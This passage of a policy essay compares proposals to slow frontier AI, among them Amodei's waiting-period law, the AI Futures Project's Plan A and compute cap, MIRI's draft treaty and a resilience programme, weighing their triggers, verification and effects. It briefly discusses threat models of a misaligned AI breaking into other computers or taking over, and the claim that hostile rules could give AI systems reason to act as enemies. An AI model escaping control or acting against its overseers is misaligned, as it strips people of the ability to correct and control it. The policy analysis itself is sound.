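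People also disagreed about whether to slow the research. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography work and limit any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. A smaller team is less likely to leak. The joint statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In Mosca's terms, *z* depends on the fastest attacker, who may not be one of the companies keeping quiet. Research also helps defenders decide which methods to switch to, as the three reassuring papers did. On balance, the case for restricting the attacks is stronger than the case for stopping the research that finds them.

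### Which features carry over

People on both sides have reason to support this kind of delay. Replacing weak cryptography is the sort of downstream defence that Narayanan and Kapoor want, and it is worth doing even if no AI ever escapes human control. For people worried about existential risk, it removes one way a misaligned AI could get into other computers. The delay also does little harm, since everyone can keep using the AI they have and companies can keep building more. It therefore probably passes Narayanan and Kapoor's robustness test, which a general slowdown may fail.

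Much of the appeal of retiring an old method on servers is that people can tell when the work is finished. An inspector can count the servers that still accept the method, though the list may miss a few forgotten devices. Some work in AI laboratories can be checked in the same way. OpenAI can check whether every training run that should have a monitor has one, and an outside evaluator could repeat the check. Defenders can count the serious software flaws found by AI that are still unpatched. A government that wanted a pause could name such tasks at the start and end the pause when they were done.

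The most important feature of the cryptography case was that experts already trusted a replacement. NIST had published its new standards two years before the companies restricted their findings, so defenders needed time only to install them. Nobody has an equivalent for a misaligned model. In Mosca's rule, *y* would be the time needed to make very capable AI safe, and no one can estimate it well enough to say whether six weeks or six years would be enough.

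The work is also divided differently in the cryptography case, where banks, hospitals and software makers replace their own systems and don't earn more by declaring the job finished early. In the slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that did the safety work also decided when that work was good enough, and each week it waited delayed its next model. Giving the decision to someone else would remove that conflict of interest, but the evaluators now inside the two companies can only report what they find.

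## Whether the proposed slowdowns have a workable plan

An organisation replacing weak cryptography knows what to install and can tell when it has finished. A plan to slow AI as a whole needs to be similarly clear about what triggers the slowdown, what developers have to slow, who checks, what work people do with the time, and what ends it. The written proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from a letter of a few paragraphs to a draft treaty, and some leave many more of these questions unanswered than others.

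### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposed law

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI company employees published in July, says society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It asks for the tools to do this but doesn't specify what event should start a slowdown, who would inspect compliance or what condition would allow speeding up again. These omissions are defensible, since people can build the tools before they agree when to use them. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, signed the letter but warned that pacing works only if countries do it together and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

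Amodei signed too, and has since made more specific proposals. In September, he proposed that AI companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. His second essay outlines a federal law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would publish serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside every frontier company. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The fifth principle is pacing, for which Amodei prefers blocking models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety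 and security.

Under this law the government could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". Somebody would have to decide what that means for each model, and Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still wants the government to have the power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

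The waiting period requires fewer judgements, but it ends after a fixed time. A company that did no safety work for 60 days could start using its model on day 61 unless the agency stepped in.

### Plan A, Plan B and a cap on computing power

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal to postpone superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents it as a scenario, like "AI 2027", but this scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. An unofficial guide, *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, sets out the steps. The United States and China agree to stop training new models, and each declares its computing infrastructure. Companies can keep running their existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule called Total Research Transparency, which makes every frontier company publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. Each government can then see what the other's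 companies are doing and object. Companies do not publish model weights, because a secret project could use them to start its own intelligence explosion.

Progress is also meant to be reversible. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces could advance on the Chinese centres, so China would destroy its computers there before they arrived. The United States would likewise destroy its computers in Mongolia before Chinese forces reached them. The scenario's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. It works only if each government believes that all of the other's computers are where the deal puts them.

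Rodriguez and Cox write in an introduction to the scenario that economic growth would still roughly double every year during the slowdown. Increasingly capable AI helps with alignment research throughout, and people hand over control once they are certain that the AI systems are aligned.

Plan B applies if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race. Lifland says the United States should then develop AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down.

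Both plans could take years to arrange, so the project has also proposed one the United States could carry out alone. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to log every job that runs on their chips, classify it by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on improving capabilities and 19% on serving customers. Governments or the companies themselves would then cap the share for capabilities, perhaps at 15%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that people should use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

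In an earlier proposal from the same project, Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies spend at least 25% of their computing power on safety research and publish nearly all of it. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research, since much research is both. But a company that has to publish its results has little reason to cheat, because its competitors would share the benefit of any capabilities research it paid for. The proposal also deals with a problem that appeared at OpenAI in August, when chips freed from one model went to training others. However, a company may keep its best code out of experiments it has to publish, so the safety research may fit its real systems less well.

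### Plan S

The most restrictive proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project calls it Plan S. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

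To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, so a hidden group of 16 would need about two years to reach the upper limit.

Better training methods would weaken this safeguard. Ho and colleagues estimated that methods become roughly three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years those 16 chips could match a training run at today's limit in under three months. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills,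 and inspectors could interview them and rely on whistleblowers. Governments would put diplomatic and economic pressure on a country that refused to comply, and could go further and disrupt its project.

The restrictions might last for decades. They could end once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and an internationally monitored project existed to continue development. The proposal does not specify the exact conditions.

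The draft treaty concentrates on how AI models are trained, and part of it may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that governments had to act before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI development. After that, inspectors would also have to control how people use models, which would be more invasive. Nine months later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, under human supervision. Whether or not that counts as "substantial", a treaty written today would probably need rules on what existing models may do.

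### A programme that slows nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience programme is also a plan, but it doesn't require a slowdown. One of its four groups of policies protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets, against shocks of any kind. Another builds capacity through research on AI risks, transparency rules for high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI. A third is direct defences: early warnings, protection against known risks, help for defenders who want to adopt AI, incident reports, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. The fourth makes sense mainly if AI is a normal technology. It includes open models, more competition, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

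Scher and colleagues doubt that this kind of adaptation can be enough. Some technologies favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be one of them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first. Software security in 2026 fits that description fairly well, since AI now finds flaws about as fast as people can patch them. But this example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to give defenders good AI early, and it doesn't show that a treaty on AI training would work better.

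The table compares the proposals. "Blank" means that the text offers nothing.

| Proposal | Trigger | What slows | Who checks | Work done meanwhile | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Blank | Automated AI development, not further defined | Blank | Security, oversight, responses to new risks | Blank |
| Amodei's law | A significantly more capable model, or one with unacceptable risk | Use of the model to build successors; in serious cases, its training or release | Embedded evaluators, agencies and licensed testers | Alignment and safeguards | 60 to 90 days, or an agency's decision |
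| 15% cap | A start date | Computing power spent on improving capabilities | Independent auditors | Negotiating a longer agreement | Plan A or Plan S |
| Plan A | A US–China deal | All new training, then the pace of progress | Both governments, and anyone who reads the published research | Alignment research and better governance | Certainty that AI is aligned |
| Plan S | A US–China deal, possibly in stages | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | Alignment research; work on misuse, unemployment and concentrated power | Several conditions, with details left open |
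| Resilience programme | None needed | Nothing | Regulators, researchers and whistleblowers | The four groups of policies | No end date |

The final column, on when to lift a slowdown, is the weakest even where it is filled in. There is no agreed test for whether an AI is aligned, so impatient leaders could declare "certainty" too early, or it might never come. The resilience programme avoids this problem because it imposes no restrictions that would need lifting. Its weakness is that no event obliges anyone to start it, so it could be delayed as long as car safety was.

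### Does anyone know what pacing means?

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that it is very easy to say one would like to pace the frontier, but "no one knows what that means", and any particular way of doing it is much harder to defend. Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, likes the idea of choosing how fast AI advances according to how well institutions are coping. But he opposes pausing AI, which he called "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in March.

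He distinguishes limits on inputs such as computing power, safety gates that a developer must pass before going further, and speed limits on how much progress may happen at a time. Each type now has a concrete proposal. Larsen and Dean published their cap on the same day as his essay, and Amodei's law, twelve days later, included both a safety gate and a speed limit. So the complaint that nobody has described a mechanism is no longer fair. Still, people who say they support pacing may support quite different mechanisms. Lifland, for example, prefers a cap on computing power, while Amodei prefers safety gates.

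Leicht also thinks that input limits are easy to game. Suppose a law reserves most of a company's chips for serving customers. The company could have a friendly customer generate training data on those chips and then buy the data back. Lifland and colleagues anticipated this, and would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on what customers do. They would also give auditors extensive access. A determined company might still find a way around these rules, but that is true of most regulation, including tax law.

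Leicht thinks a slowdown method is urgently needed because nobody has worked one out. He expects politicians to become alarmed about the speed of AI sooner or later, with or without a deal with China. If no careful method is ready by then, he thinks they will shut down a laboratory or two, or summon the chief executives and tell them that recursive self-improvement is banned. If he is right, even opponents of slowdowns should want someone to draft a good plan for one.

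### Stopping first and planning later

Some people who want to stop AI altogether reject the demand for a plan. They argue that if your house is on fire, you put out the fire before deciding how to prevent the next one or whether to keep living there. They think everyone should have a say in what follows, and that the public needs time to learn enough about AI to take part. They would use that time mainly for social reform and less for technical research. Their suggestions include a right to speak to a person when dealing with a large organisation, a right to appeal to a human against important automated decisions, and payment for people whose data AI companies use.

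Earlier pauses give this argument some support. The 2012 pause in bird flu research began without a specific plan and still led to new funding rules. But those rules came about because an agency with authority over the research wrote them.

The comparison with a fire is weaker on two points. A fire usually stays out once it has been extinguished, but governments would have to keep enforcing a halt in AI against companies and countries that gain by ignoring it. They would therefore need methods of inspection and enforcement from the start. Supporters of the normal technology view would also deny that the house is on fire, so an argument that depends on that premise for its urgency can't persuade them.

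The suggested reforms also don't require a halt. The European Union has given people a right to contest some fully automated decisions since 2018, and AI has kept advancing rapidly. A year without new models might let legislators give such laws more attention, but the laws wouldn't determine when development should resume. The people making this argument can reasonably leave the shape of a future society to later debate, but they need to specify who would maintain the halt and who would have the authority to end it.

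### What a pause would reward

An informal conversation published as *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* raises a different worry, that a pause with a good plan would still go wrong because of what it encourages people to do. The critic is antra, a contributor at a group called Anima Labs. Antra makes several claims:

- The reward for cheating is enormous, and AI is useful even in secret. A hidden nuclear weapon has little everyday value, but a hidden AI can earn money or give its owner better political advice.
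- Regulation would make unregulated AI more valuable, so research and chips would scatter to places that nobody monitors. Antra doubts that a ban on training new AI could hold for more than three or four years.
- Politics would make it virtually impossible to lift a pause, and everyone involved could foresee this.
- Rules that treat AI as an enemy would give AI systems a reason to behave like one.

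The possibility of secret use makes the nuclear precedent less reassuring. But running AI is easier to hide than building the most powerful systems, which takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and rare skills. Plan S relies on those bottlenecks, which will hold for as long as progress needs large amounts of computing power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may already be changing.

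Biologists, the nuclear powers and the US government have all ended pauses of their own, so past pauses don't support the claim that nobody could lift one. An AI pause could be different if it lasted long enough for whole industries to depend on it.

Antra adds that any single weakness makes a pause infeasible, but that standard is too high. A ban that people began to evade after three years would still have given researchers those three years, and Scher and colleagues think even five years might reduce the risk substantially. The ban would be a failure only if the race that followed was worse than the one it interrupted. Antra also values futures in which humans have lost power but other minds flourish, and considers it abhorrent to reject all such futures. Few voters would weigh the risks of a pause that way.

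The person who interviewed antra had advocated a pause and left the interview more wary of one. He still thought a slowdown could have good incentives if people worked them out in advance, and he considered Plan A a reasonable place to start.

### How much time the proposals would buy

Published estimates suggest that Amodei's waiting period would gain much less than the "extra year or two" he hopes for.

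| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about two weeks later |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation arrives about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities | An intelligence explosion arrives about a year later |
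| Plan A | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 |

Most of these figures are medians from the AI Futures Project's model, with wide uncertainty. Plan A's ten years come from a scenario that the project calls plausible enough to aim for. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they also used the project's model, so their results aren't independent confirmation.

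The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose research would go twice as fast with the new model as without AI, and goes 1.8 times as fast with the old one. During a 60-day wait, the company does 54 days' worth of the work it could have done with the new model, so it loses six days. The loss grows when each model improves a lot on the last and when there are many generations. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", and it does have the most effect when that loop is running fast.

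Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about Anthropic's voluntary 14 days. He had earlier compared the company to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure, and wants the car to stop. Lifland is milder, calling the 60 to 90 days a good first step and valuing even the 14 days as practice.

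The waiting period is only one part of Amodei's proposal, and an agency that could extend it or block a model might gain far more time. But Amodei thinks a year or two is needed, and the principles don't commit the government to a year, so it is unclear where the time beyond the waiting period would come from.

### Whether one country can slow down alone

Lifland suspects that Amodei expects to make the risk very small with little help from other countries. Lifland disagrees because he thinks this would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious, with negotiations to follow. Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A with Lifland, told Axios (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

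Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up after around six months. An agreement between the two countries alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. If those figures still hold, the year or two Amodei wants is longer than the American lead he wants to protect.

He has two possible answers. One is to lengthen the American lead over China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to restrict China's access to AI technology and thinks the lead is already large enough for reasonable precautions. The other answer, from Lifland and colleagues, is that slowing American AI development would also slow China's, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. The size of this effect is uncertain, but it means each month of American restraint would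 shorten the lead by less than a month.

A national slowdown could still leave most of the danger in place. In an illustration by Lifland and colleagues, a takeoff at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. Careful American regulation reduces that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. That 40% allows each of three companies roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe a month. Lifland and colleagues contrast this with American aviation rules, which permit a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The numbers are only examples, but anyone who believed them would probably want more than domestic law.

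Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about an international agreement, though he is fairly pessimistic about both. He adds that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

### Bargaining with China

Chinese leaders have said things that leave room for a deal. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* cites a speech in which Xi Jinping said that AI must be "secure and controllable" as a sign that China is more security-minded about AI than the United States. The speech is weak evidence, though, because "controllable" may refer as much to the party controlling what AI says as to preventing AI from escaping.

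Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the Atlantic Council reported in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. The visit led to the incident hotline that Amodei praised, which is useful in an emergency but doesn't slow AI development.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared danger doesn't settle which country ends up stronger. Plan A would appeal to China because Chinese companies would see American algorithms and have time to catch up. Those terms are also the most likely to make Washington reject the deal. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The objection also applies to Amodei, who wants both coordination with China and tight controls on its access to chips. He can argue that the controls give China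 a reason to negotiate, but China might conclude that the United States wants to keep its lead permanently.

Plan A argues that China would accept a deal because it is behind, and falling further behind becomes more frightening as AI grows more powerful. A deal would remove that fear. Plan A says less about why the United States would accept, since its scenario assumes an American government that acts well. It predicts fierce opposition from the leading AI companies.

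Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if both sides agreed in advance on warning signs and on brakes that each could enforce. The warning signs would oblige leaders to act, whereas the treaties in Plans A and S begin when leaders choose to make a deal. A shared list of warnings might also be easier to negotiate than a halt, because a government that considers the danger remote would expect never to have to stop.

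Governments would still have to verify compliance. They could measure much of what Plans A and S require, such as the number of chips, buildings, electricity use and the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to chips at first, because methods for checking them remotely aren't ready. Negotiators of the nuclear test ban couldn't agree on far fewer inspections between 1958 and 1963. People would also have to make the hardest judgements, such as whether a discrepancy in the figures is an accounting error or a secret project, and whether a piece of research is about safety or capabilities. Governments that distrust each other may interpret the same evidence differently.

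### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some basis. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In most industries, leading companies that agreed to slow down together would break competition law. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. A law that applied them too widely would protect the companies that can afford them.

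Other parts of the proposal are hard to explain as self-interest. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states pass stricter laws, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. A company that wanted legal protection would ask for the opposite on both points. The waiting period applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would restrict the leading companies more than those behind them.

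It is therefore better to judge each rule separately than to ask whether Amodei is sincere. A rule is hard to capture if it applies equally to everyone at the frontier and leaves regulators little discretion. Lifland and colleagues prefer limits on computing power partly for this reason. They warn that companies would pressure assessors to call their models safe, and that a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. Both dangers are greater with Amodei's safety gates. Plan A is the least open to the charge, since it would make the leaders publish their algorithms and let dozens of companies catch up.

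### Which elements depend on a fast takeoff

Several elements of the proposals would be worth having on either view, including incident reports, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan, Kapoor and the "AI 2027" side endorsed most of these together in 2025. Published figures on how companies use their computing power would also be useful. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could watch the figures for signs of one, while a sceptic could use them to show that none was happening. The audits would cost money, but they wouldn't slow anyone's research much.

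Both sides could also accept the waiting period. Lifland and colleagues note that limits on which models may do AI research have larger effects when takeoff is fast. Sceptics of a fast takeoff might accept such limits because they expect them to make little difference. Lifland and colleagues would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, so the public would usually have a model before its maker could use it for AI research. That would give institutions some time to react, which Narayanan and Kapoor should welcome. Like Narayanan's rule against closed-loop research, the waiting period would limit how AI is used to build AI, but it would take effect sooner and restrict work that companies already do.

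The case for a cap on computing power for capabilities research is less clear. If companies moved chips from research to customers, people could use existing AI more, and on the normal technology view most of the benefit comes from such use. Leicht observes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks have made similar suggestions, though neither is known for wanting to slow AI down. But a 15% limit would severely restrict research, and someone who expects people to remain a bottleneck would probably see no reason to make it compulsory.

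The case for the two treaties depends much more on expecting superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that others might support a halt because of unemployment or misuse, but a ban on research and a worldwide search for chips would be an extraordinary response to either. Plan S is close to the nonproliferation policy that Narayanan and Kapoor think would make a normal technology more dangerous. Plan A is meant to avoid the concentration of power they dislike, and it spreads knowledge widely, but it still begins with a global halt to training and keeps the weights of frontier models secret.

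In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz suggests that opponents of pacing imagine progress that is very fast by historical standards but "not all that fast" compared with what he expects. Someone who expects this slower progress can support most of Amodei's law as a precaution that sacrifices little, but would have little reason to put American data centres in Mongolia.

The resilience programme is divided in the same way. People worried about existential risk can support its early warnings, expertise in government and defences without giving up anything. But they would object to releasing the most capable models openly, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
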